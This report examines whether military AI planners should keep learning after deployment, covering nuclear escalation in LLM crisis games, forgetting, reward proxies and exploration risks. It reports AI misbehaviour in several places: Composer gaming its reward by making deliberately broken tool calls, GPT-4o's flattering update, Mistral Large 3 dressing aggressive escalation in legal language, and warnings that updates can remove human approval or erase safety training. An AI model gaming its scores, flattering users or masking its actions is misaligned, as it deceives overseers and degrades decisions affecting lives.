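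The opponent reacts within a battle, but its parameters stay fixed, so it does not learn from one battle to the next. A real enemy who had seen the bombers' tactics might prepare for them next time. But the ban on replanning makes the test stricter than real operations, where a staff can respond. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) reports that parallel computing can simulate enough alternatives to support a ground commander during a battle, at least in some scenarios. It leaves open whether partial results can speed up the next round of replanning.

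### Escalation in simulated crises

Crisis simulations test how models handle uncertainty about an opponent's intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

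In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported this as nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, whereas King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats. The models used nuclear weapons less often than that. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical ones, meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini 3 Flash once chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the simulation had randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model made a concession, even when losing.

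GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline, and in every game with one. In two of the games with a deadline, Gemini 3 Flash cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats and predicted restraint, just before GPT-5.2 launched the attack that ended the game. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change in behaviour. Whatever the cause, Gemini 3 Flash had an accurate record of its opponent's past moves, and the opponent then behaved differently. A system that updated its parameters from the same record could easily have made the same mistake, so relying on past behaviour in planning is risky whether or not the model is fixed.

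Models escalate much less when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) asked eight models for recommendations on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation. The rate for nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22% and was highest for GLM-4.7.

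Payne's rate is higher partly because Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of independent decisions would do so at least once in 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28% of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's 64%, so the rest of the difference probably comes from that study's set-up, in which models had an opponent to beat and each escalation could provoke another.

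Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and the share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model with fixed parameters can still be unpredictable, which weakens one of the main reasons for keeping it fixed. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

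The wording of a request can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. The rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change significantly for the other five models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), based on a simulated dispute over Greenland, found that all eight of its models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest possible escalation score while justifying its actions in legal and institutional language. A reviewer who read only the justifications could have missed how aggressive the actions were.

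These benchmarks have no correct answers and no human scores for comparison, and some differences in the models' advice may reflect real strategy. For example, models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea (31%) and least often when advising the United States (10%), and the two countries' doctrines differ. But two officers who enter the same facts in different words may still get different advice, and better intelligence will not prevent that. The staff can exclude nuclear options through the constraints in g, but a general tendency towards force is harder to remove because it depends on the parameters.

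### What a fixed model can absorb

A fixed model copes best with changes that somebody can state as facts and that its method already takes into account. An illustrative calculation shows where this stops working. Suppose that a planner estimates how many of 100 missiles will reach the port if the defenders fire two interceptors at each. If each interceptor hits with probability q, independently of the other, the number is

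100 × (1 − q)²

At q = 0.6, 16 missiles get through. If a new jammer lowers q to 0.4, an officer enters the new value and the estimate correctly rises to 36.

Suppose instead that the opponent fits decoys that fool both interceptors 40% of the time, and that the interceptors otherwise always hit. A single interceptor still hits 60% of the time, so q is still 0.6 and the planner still predicts that 16 missiles will get through, but 40 do. Measuring q more accurately would not help, because the formula assumes that the two interceptors fail independently. A programmer could correct the formula. With a language model, an officer could explain the decoys in a sentence and the model might well plan around them, but the officer would have to understand the decoys first.

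| What is new | What the staff can enter | Can a fixed model absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, losses and available forces | The current figures | Yes |
| A weapon whose performance is known | Its range, speed and hit rate | Usually, if the method uses those figures |
| Rules of engagement | The rule, as text or a constraint | Yes, with a separate check for violations |
| The meaning of a familiar sign | An explanation | Only after somebody has worked it out |
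| The opponent's response to the plan | A forecast or a simulated opponent | Partly, as far as the forecast is right |
| A change nobody has noticed | Nothing | No |

The situations in the first three rows make up much of a headquarters' daily work, and the case for learning during operations is weak for them. A capable opponent will try to operate in the other three. At first, the only evidence of a change there may be a run of unexpected and unexplained losses. An officer could put the past week's results into a language model's prompt and ask it to look for a pattern. This would not change the model's parameters, but if the system kept those results and used them in later plans, it would already be learning from experience.

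## How a system can keep learning after it is fielded

The smallest step a headquarters can take towards a system that keeps learning is to save each week's results and give its planning model access to them. It can also train a small add-on while the main model stays fixed, retrain the whole model at a central site, or let the model's parameters change during operations. These methods differ in how much data they need, how quickly they take effect, and how easily staff can inspect and undo a change.

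### Four ways to keep learning

Suppose the launchers near the port used to leave about twenty minutes after firing and now leave after five. The simplest method puts the new cases into memory, m in the formula p = f(s, m, θ, g). Software saves each sighting with its time and place, then retrieves the most similar ones when the model next plans a launcher hunt. One well-observed case can affect the next plan. An officer can read the stored cases and delete a false one so that it no longer affects later plans. But the officer can't tell from reading a case how the model will use it, and a fixed model may ignore the case or apply it too widely.

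Engineers usually build an add-on with a technique called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A large model keeps its parameters in tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the add-on holds 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many. Nobody can read those numbers the way an officer reads a list of sightings, so testers have to compare the model's plans with and without the add-on. Unloading the add-on restores the original model exactly. Removing the effect of one false report is harder because it has spread across all 16,000 numbers, so engineers would normally retrain the add-on without that report.

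Central retraining changes θ itself. DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) describes it as a long and arduous process that takes the system offline. A headquarters can nevertheless keep using the old version while engineers train the next one, but it has to wait for the whole update cycle to finish. The advantages are that testers can examine a version that does not change, and staff can reinstall the old one if the new one performs poorly.

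When parameters change during operations, the system takes a small step after each result or batch of results. For a forecast with one parameter θ, the launchers' expected departure time, the step could be

θ ← θ + α × (observed time − θ)

With α at 0.2, the forecast falls from 20 minutes to 17 after the first five-minute departure, to 9.9 after five of them and to 6.6 after ten. With α at 0.5, it falls to 5.5 after five. But if somebody then wrongly reports a departure after 60 minutes, a forecast of 5 jumps to 32.5, compared with 16 when α is 0.2. Large models take the same kind of step, but each step changes many predictions at once. The model in use at noon may differ from the version testers checked that morning. Engineers can reload a saved copy, but it will lack everything the model has learned since, true or false.

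| Method | Data it needs | When it acts | How to inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | One good case or more | At the next plan or memory refresh | Read the entries | Delete an entry |
| Small add-on | Perhaps a hundred scored attempts, often more | After a short training run | Test with and without it | Unload it |
| Central retraining | Large collections of old and new records | After a full update cycle | Test a version that stays still | Reinstall the old version |
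| Updates during operations | A steady supply of prompt, reliable scores | After each result or batch | Monitor it continuously | Reload a saved copy |

The methods can also be combined: engineers can train an add-on centrally, or update it every few minutes while people use the model.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When training changes parameters that a model uses for several tasks, the model can lose an earlier ability, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because training adjusts the parameters to reduce error on the new data without measuring error on the old data. For example, a model that learned to plan around radar-guided missiles may get worse at it after two months of training only on drone raids, even though the missiles have not changed. The staff might not notice until the opponent used missiles again.

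Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), makes important parameters costly to move. They compare it to a spring that anchors each parameter to its old value. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the quantity that training minimises as

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

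L_new is the loss, or error, on the new task, and θ*ᵢ is the value parameter i had after training on the old task. λ sets the overall strength of the springs, and Fᵢ sets the stiffness of each one. Fᵢ comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, and is large when a small change in parameter i would greatly alter the model's answers on the old data.

In a model with one parameter, θ, suppose the old task has a loss of θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the new task has a loss of (θ − 4)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 4. F is 1 here, so training minimises (θ − 4)²/2 + λθ²/2. Setting the slope to zero gives (θ − 4) + λθ = 0, so θ = 4/(1 + λ).

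| λ | θ | Loss on the old task | Loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Without a penalty, the model learns the new task perfectly and forgets the old one. With a penalty of strength λ = 3, it keeps most of the old ability but learns little of the new task. No value of λ brings both losses to zero, because the tasks need different values of the same parameter. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (learning new ones). The right λ for a planner would depend on how likely the old conditions are to return, which the staff has to guess.

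With more parameters, EWC can sometimes avoid the conflict. Suppose the old task depends only on θ₁, while the new one needs θ₁ and θ₂ to add up to 4. If both start at zero, ordinary training moves each to 2, which raises the old task's loss to 2. EWC penalizes changes to θ₁ but not to θ₂, so training leaves θ₁ at 0 and moves θ₂ to 4. Both losses are then zero. Large models have many parameters, but developers need to test how many can change for a new task without harming old ones.

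EWC's mathematical justification also becomes less certain as tasks accumulate. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers two tasks, and that Huszár questioned in 2018 whether the penalty suits longer sequences. Stiffness can build up too. If nine earlier tasks each added a spring of strength 1 anchored at 0, θ would settle at 4/10, a tenth of the way to the value the new task needs. An opponent that changes tactics every few weeks would produce that many tasks within a year.

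### Replay and the loss of plasticity

Replay protects old abilities more directly, by mixing stored examples of the old task into training on the new one. If a share w of the examples is old, the one-parameter model settles at θ = 4 × (1 − w). Half old examples give θ = 2, the same as EWC with λ = 1, and three-quarters give θ = 1, the same as λ = 3. The two methods agree exactly here only because the old loss is a simple curve that the penalty reproduces. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old loss near the old solution, while replay measures that loss on stored examples.

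Replay requires someone to keep the old training cases, which a headquarters may hold on separate classified networks. Engineers can instead train a second model to generate imitations, with some loss of accuracy. Replay also preserves outdated associations along with old skills. If fuel lorries used to signal a launch but now supply infantry, replaying old photographs of them will keep teaching the model to expect launches. Recording the date and circumstances of each case might help the model learn that both patterns were true at different times.

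A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things, which is a problem even when forgetting is acceptable. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks, using a standard image collection and reinforcement learning problems. Networks trained with standard methods gradually lost plasticity until they learned no better than a shallow network, one with very few layers.

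One way this can happen involves a common type of network unit, which outputs max(0, wx + b), where x is its input. If training pushes b so low that wx + b is negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to w and b then make no difference to the output, so training leaves them unchanged and the unit stops learning. Randomly resetting a few little-used units from time to time is one remedy. The problem has persisted since the 2024 result, and a 2026 review of learning in commercial systems still lists maintaining plasticity among the challenges. A planner could therefore pass its tests in the first month of a war and adapt poorly in the twelfth, so a short trial would miss the fault.

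### What DARPA's programme measured

DARPA tried to solve these problems together in its Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which it announced in 2017 and has since completed. "Lifelong" here means much the same as "continual". According to DARPA's *L2M*, the aim was a system that becomes more expert while it works, stays within safety limits and does not forget. DARPA thought this especially important for defence because military situations can be unpredictable.

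Many of the early ideas came from biology. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) lists a team at the University of California, Irvine, that planned to study how the hippocampus and cortex divide the work of memory. A Wyoming team wanted software to select stored memories by context and recombine them, and a Tufts team studied how salamanders regenerate.

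Later in the programme, five groups built complete systems for different simulated worlds. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, compared them on five measures. Backward transfer, for example, is a system's score on a known task after it learns something new, divided by its score before. If the score falls from 80 to 60, backward transfer is 0.75. Forward transfer is the same ratio for a task the system has not yet practised. The other three measure how well the system retains what it has learned over its whole life, and how its final performance and learning speed compare with those of a specialist trained on one task. The table gives average results for five of the systems' configurations.

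| System | Retention (threshold 0) | Forward transfer (1) | Backward transfer (1) | Performance against specialist (1) | Learning speed against specialist (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household object search | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Drone recognising vehicles and signs | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Driving, one long block per task | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
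| StarCraft II, one long block per task | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 16.18 |
| StarCraft II, alternating tasks | −6.13 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 |

Forward transfer met its threshold in 13 of the 18 configurations, and retention in only 3. Baker and colleagues report 52 of 90 thresholds met in their text and 45 of 85 in a table caption, a little over half either way. They concede that a retention threshold of zero may be too strict because it requires perfect memory. A small loss on an old task could be acceptable if the system learned the new one quickly.

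One group compared two designs for recognising household objects. The first learned 3.4 times as efficiently as a specialist but had a retention score of −20.8. The second learned 1.6 times as efficiently as the specialist and had a retention score of −0.4. The group chose to develop the second design further because it was more stable.

Another group tested the trade-off on simulated driving by cutting the strength of a preservation mechanism to a tenth. Retention rose from −2.73 to 0.26, although the reasoning behind EWC implies that weaker preservation should cause more forgetting. The rise fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and learning speed roughly halved. The group had predicted that strong preservation would do harm in this test because the tasks came in short, shuffled blocks and the system was protecting half-learned versions of them. A planner that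 trains on a few days of fighting at a time could have the same problem.

The StarCraft II system came closest to command decisions. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy* (Sur, Daniels and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases. During the wake phase, an ordinary reinforcement learner trains on the current game. During the sleep phase, a second model learns to imitate the first one's recent choices along with replayed experience from earlier games. To draw on those earlier skills, the learner uses the second model's suggested actions more than 80% of the time at the start of the next wake phase, but less than 20% of the time by halfway through, as it relies more on its own choices.

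The system had to decide when to sleep without being told that a new game had begun. An earlier version scored −0.53 on retention when it used a statistical test for changes in the environment, up from −5.68 with a fixed schedule. Baker and colleagues regard this as evidence that detecting changes matters, but the difference is only about as large as its standard error. The games were small exercises in moving units to defeat particular enemies or collect minerals. None required weighing objectives, allocating tankers or comparing courses of action, as a staff does.

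These systems predate the language models that newer planning tools use, so DARPA's results are weak evidence of how well current models would learn. Designers of newer systems are still trying to overcome the two difficulties the programme measured, forgetting and slow learning.

### The commercial case for continual learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many fielded reinforcement learning systems should never stop learning. Their argument applies when the environment is too complex for the system to find an ideal policy with its capacity, data and time, and when a trustworthy score keeps arriving after deployment. A program that has solved checkers fails the first condition, so it gains nothing from further learning.

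If both conditions hold, they see four reasons why a fixed policy will fall behind. The system's own actions change the environment, the environment changes for other reasons, the people in charge change their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. All four occur in war, though a staff can handle a change in goals by editing g.

Commercial examples show how quickly learning can work when feedback is plentiful. Cursor Tab suggests programmers' next edits and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a new version, collect users' responses and train again in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft introduced an online learning system in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The system let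 drivers complete millions more rides a year and increased annual revenue by more than $30 million. Lyft tested it by alternating between the old and new policies and comparing the results.

A headquarters has far less data to learn from than Cursor Tab, which receives about 25 million requests in an hour and a half. An air headquarters that issued one order a day with an illustrative 1,000 missions in it, and could score every mission separately, would need 68 years to collect as many examples. Damage reports are also slower and less reliable as a score than a programmer's immediate choice. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that delayed, missing or misleading scores are a problem, and they limit their position to cases where the score can be trusted. Under that limit, their argument applies better to narrow parts of planning with quick, measurable results, such as forecasting how long crews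 take to rearm an aircraft, than to whole plans.

They also answer the objection that periodic retraining already lets systems adapt. They accept that retraining is a form of continual learning, but say that people usually decide when to do it and may wait until performance has fallen badly. Letting the system decide could shorten the delay. In a military setting, it would also remove a step where someone approves the update.

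A fixed policy can become unsafe as conditions change, but this does not show that continuous updates carry less risk than a tested release every few days. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that people can switch to.

### Learning around a fixed model

Much of the delay and risk comes from changing the main model, so several designs from 2026 leave it unchanged. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) improves a guardrail, a program that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. Users report some of the guardrail's mistakes, and a language model turns the reports into written rules. When similar cases have received opposite labels, the software adds narrower rules to tell them apart. It periodically rebuilds the set of rules from all the reports, because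 only adding rules would leave duplicates and contradictions.

The software does not show a broad rule to the guardrail until enough evidence supports it. For a rule with s confirmations and c contradictions, it calculates

confidence = the lower δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how accurate the rule might be given that evidence, and the lower quantile is a cautious estimate. With no contradictions, the formula reduces to δ^(1/(1 + s)). Suppose a planner used the same method for the rule that launchers leave after five minutes, with illustrative values of 0.05 for δ and 0.7 for the required confidence. One confirmation gives 0.22, so the planner would not see the rule. Eight give 0.72, which is enough. With twenty confirmations, the planner would still see the rule after three contradictions but not after a fourth.

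LiSA did better than other memory-based methods on three sets of privacy and safety decisions, and it remained robust when 20% of the labels were wrong. The reports in those tests concerned single yes-or-no decisions, which are much easier to label than a plan. LiSA's written rules would suit a staff that wants to read and correct what its software has learned.

*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) names defence as a use from the outset. Its robots keep the base model's parameters fixed and store new experience in "capsules", a design modelled on the division between cortex and hippocampus that DARPA's researchers also studied. A capsule holds a movement that worked, the positions of the objects around it, and the circumstances in which to use it. The robot shifts and rotates the stored movement to fit a new scene.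 It saves another capsule, without needing a human to label the case, when the base model's confidence is low, the situation is near the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and sensors confirm that the action succeeded.

After the robots had worked through a series of altered conditions, success on individual skills rose from 74.0% to 87.9%, and accuracy on ten chains of skills rose from 70.3% to 80.5%. But on complete tasks, the five types of robot improved by only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points. If a task consisted of three independent skills, the gain in individual skills would raise task success from 41% to 68%. Singh and colleagues say that the figures measure different units and cannot be multiplied in this way. The small gain on complete tasks is more relevant to a force that needs to complete them. Singh and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these rates.

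Singh and colleagues tested forgetting only in simulation, across five environments in sequence. Performance on earlier environments fell by an average of 0.5 points with capsules and 11.4 points with LoRA. Capsules forget less largely because each skill is stored separately, so a new capsule does not overwrite an old one. But memory is finite, so the software merges similar capsules and deletes unused ones. A rarely needed skill could be lost that way, and they leave open which knowledge to keep when memory is full.

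The system also learns only from successes close to what it already knows, so it cannot acquire an entirely new kind of skill or learn from a failure it detects in the field. The "missions" in the tests include sweeping for bombs and following a convoy, but each is a sequence of three to six robot skills. The language model that orders these skills is fixed, so the planning does not improve as the system learns.

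*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of LoRA, a type of trained add-on. In its test, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, adapting as Qwen3-8B improved. The system worked through 100 scenarios in five groups, stored its attempts for replay and updated a LoRA add-on while the model stayed in use.

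| Method | Success on later, unseen groups | Success on all groups at the end | Average loss on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| Best trained add-on | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The final score includes scenarios the add-on had trained on, so the 61.2% on unseen ones is a better guide to how it would perform on new scenarios. With one of the simpler training methods, results improved as the system replayed past attempts for longer, up to 25 updates. Training became unstable when it kept them for 50, because the old attempts came from a version of the model that behaved too differently from the current one.

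Fallah and colleagues found that a trained add-on forgot less than a memory of examples, while Singh and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different tasks, training methods and kinds of memory. One memory put past examples into a prompt, and the other stored movements that software could adjust geometrically. Replay may also explain part of the add-on's better result in Fallah and colleagues' study. Neither study shows whether memory or add-ons are generally better for planners. Combining them may work better than using either alone. In one of Singh and colleagues' robot simulations, LoRA alone succeeded 64.7% of the time, capsules alone 70.9% and both together 74.3%.

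None of these 2026 tests involved a staff planning missions. The attacker in Fallah and colleagues' test adapted, as a military opponent would, but an automatic checker scored every attempt immediately. A direct test would give the same series of air planning problems to a fixed planner, a planner with a memory and a planner with a trained add-on. The opponent would change tactics several times, sometimes returning to an old one, and the planners would receive only late and partly wrong reports, as a real staff does.

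## How learning during operations can make plans worse

A planning system that learns from the late and partly wrong reports of a real war can lose an ability it had, learn to maximize the wrong score or stop collecting the data that would correct it. An opponent can also mislead it on purpose. Most of the measured evidence comes from commercial software and laboratory tests. The military evidence consists mainly of official warnings, simulations and a Ukrainian reward scheme in which people do the learning.

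### Abilities lost in an update

Catastrophic forgetting is hardest to notice when it damages an ability the staff rarely needs. Suppose a planner handles 1,000 tasks a month, two of which are rescues of downed aircrew. An update raises its success on the other 998 from 90% to 92% but cuts its success on rescues from 90% to 40%. Overall success rises from 90% to 91.9%, so a staff watching that figure would keep the update. A failed rescue would not alert the staff either, because at the old success rate at least one of the two rescues would fail in 19% of months.

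Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the U.S. Defense Department, warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that military systems that learn after fielding can regress in this way. They call for monitoring, periodic re-testing and strict version control. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) add in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a language model that keeps learning could accidentally unlearn its safety training. These are warnings about possible effects, not measurements of a fielded planner.

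One defence is to keep separate test cases for every vital ability, including those the staff rarely uses. On 50 stored rescue problems, the illustrative planner would go from about 45 successes to about 20, a drop that would be easy to notice. But such tests protect only the abilities that somebody thought to list. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it agree with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the planned tests generally looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. Once the company decided to remove the update, doing so took about 24 hours. The equivalent in a headquarters would be a planner that no longer objects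 when a commander favours a bad course of action.

### Scores that stand in for the objective

OpenAI traced the change partly to the update's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. It believes that this and other adjustments weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. A rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

For a planner, a similar proxy would be the share of its plans that staff approve. Suppose staff approve 90% of familiar plans, which succeed 60% of the time, and 50% of unusual plans, which succeed 80% of the time. A planner that learns from approvals will propose more familiar plans and get worse results.

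The number of targets struck is another tempting proxy, because crews can often film a strike as it happens. In the port example, suppose that a sortie against supply trucks succeeds 90% of the time and one against mobile launchers 30%. Twenty sorties would hit 18 trucks or 6 launchers, so a planner scored on hits would send every aircraft after trucks while missiles kept landing on the port. The staff could give launchers more points, and the planner would switch to them once a launcher was worth more than three trucks (0.9 / 0.3). But the plan would then depend on a number that somebody has to choose and keep up to date.

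Ukraine has had to choose such numbers for its drone crews, who earn points for confirmed strikes and exchange them for equipment. The Ministry of Defence calls this a direct incentive. A Russian infantryman was at first worth only 3 points. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, an opinion article that quotes several drone operators, Shevko (2025) reports that some teams chased armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close. Commanders agreed to raise the value to 6 points, and it later reached 12. Flights deep behind Russian lines earned nothing if nobody could film the result, and some units withheld intelligence from neighbouring units. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko of the 429th drone regiment blamed a minority of selfish commanders for such behaviour rather than the points.

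The right values also change as the opponent reacts. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) quotes the head of the agency that runs the scheme as saying that the shift towards targeting soldiers came after Russia pulled its equipment back and began relying on small infantry groups. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports the ministry's announcement on 4 December that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for a jet-powered drone as for an older propeller-driven one. Crews can act on a new list of points the same day, but a planner whose parameters reflect the old list would need retraining.

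A rising score may not mean that the war is going better, either. Ukraine's monthly count of drone hits had climbed to 257,264 by October, but Averre (2026) points out in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that a hit does not necessarily destroy its target.

Learning software can also exploit gaps in the scoring that its developers did not foresee. Cursor, which makes the code-suggestion system Cursor Tab, retrains a coding agent called Composer on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports modest gains, including a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied replies from users, but also two faults. Cursor at first discarded every attempt in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because this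 avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written.

A headquarters that scored only the plans it carried out would leave the same gap in its scoring as Cursor's first rule did. On a hard problem, the planner could avoid a bad score by proposing an unusable plan.

Jackson and colleagues began counting broken calls as failures, and they changed the reward for edits after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer of them. They argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users notice bad work. A headquarters has less of that protection, because its staff may wait days for a damage report that may count only hits, whereas Composer's users react within an hour. Scoring a plan on several measures can help, but OpenAI's experience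 suggests that adding a measure can also reduce the influence of a better one.

### Bad luck that a planner never corrects

A planner can go wrong even with a perfect score if its own choices determine which data it collects. Suppose that it estimates the chance of losing an aircraft on a route as

estimated loss rate = (1 + losses) / (10 + flights)

Before any flights, the planner estimates a 10% chance of loss on a route, as if it had already recorded one loss in ten flights. Statisticians call this starting point a Beta(1, 9) prior. The planner avoids any route with an estimate above 15%.

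| Flights | Losses | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/10 = 10% | Fly |
| 2 | 1 | 2/12 = 17% | Avoid |
| 4 | 1 | 2/14 = 14% | Fly |
| 40 | 0 | 1/50 = 2% | Fly |

After one loss in two flights, the planner stops using the route. It collects no more data there, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If the loss had come on the fourth flight, the planner would have kept using the route and could have corrected its estimate. If the true loss rate is 5%, about one planner in seven will lose an aircraft in its first three flights (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%) and abandon a route that is safer than it first assumed.

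Good luck corrects itself more easily, because a planner that underestimates the danger keeps flying and meets the losses. Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that it persists even if a bad start only reduces later sampling and does not end it. In Denrell's example, a learner samples an option with a true mean of zero twice, then takes ten more samples if the mean so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. On average, the later samples bring an early mean of +1 down to 1/6, but an early mean of −1 only up to −2/3. About 59% of learners end up with a negative mean, although they simply average their results. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but an air planner has to make a flight to get each sample.

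Tests outside the military suggest that language models are prone to this mistake. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to either a better or a worse partner. Over 30 runs, they usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept to it, often choosing the worse one. A standard algorithm for such problems mostly chose the better partner but still occasionally tried the other. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that making models' answers more random changed their outward behaviour but not their underlying strategy. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), training on choice tasks improved models' overall results but made them more likely to abandon the best option for good.

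A planner can escape the trap by giving old evidence less weight. If the weight of the two flights halves after a week, they count as half a loss in one flight, and the estimate falls to 1.5/11, or 14%. The planner then tries the route again. But it would also return to a route that really is dangerous. Two losses in four flights give an estimate of 21%, which falls to 17% after one week and 14% after two, when the planner would send another crew.

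### Experiments that cost lives

Sending that crew is an experiment, and so is any other flight that a planner proposes partly to learn. Suppose a force flies 1,000 missions a month on a route where it loses 2% of its aircraft, and moves 50 of them to an alternative. If the alternative's true loss rate is 1%, moving all the missions there would save ten aircraft a month. But reliably distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 flights on each route, or almost four years at 50 a month. (This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.) If the alternative's loss rate is 20%, about 44 flights on each route are enough, but the force loses about nine aircraft on the alternative. A sensible staff would stop sooner, with weaker evidence.

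Many learning algorithms vary their choices at random to gather data, so planning software may run experiments that nobody knowingly approved. An officer who sees an unusual route cannot tell whether the software predicts that it will work or is only testing it. Some outcomes are also too rare to learn from safely. Behdin and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm may treat a disaster as impossible because its data contain none. If 1% of flights on a route are lost, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 flights will pass without a loss.

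No public trial appears to have measured how much harm such experiments cause in a military planner. A force could restrict experiments to decisions where a mistake would do little harm, test dangerous options in a simulator or send uncrewed aircraft first. But a simulator cannot reveal a danger its programmers left out, and an opponent might let a cheap drone pass and then shoot at a transport aircraft.

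### Different lessons and shared mistakes

Chance can also make copies of the same planner disagree. Suppose two headquarters start with the route planner above and then lose contact. The first loses an aircraft in its first two flights along a route, while the second flies the route 40 times without a loss. Their planners now put the chance of losing an aircraft there at 17% and 2%, although both followed the same rule. In a joint raid, the first headquarters might send its tankers another way while the second expected to refuel from them along the route.

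No public test of this problem with real headquarters seems to exist either. The nearest evidence is the delegation experiment, where agents facing the same choice settled on opposite partners in different runs.

When contact returns, the two staffs should combine their records before calculating a new estimate. Their combined record of one loss in 42 flights gives 2/52, or 4%, whereas averaging their two estimates gives 9%. Neural networks do not store counts that staffs can add together, and averaging the parameters of two networks may produce one that performs worse than either. Combining records can also mislead, for example if the two headquarters flew at different times of day and each estimate was right for its own conditions.

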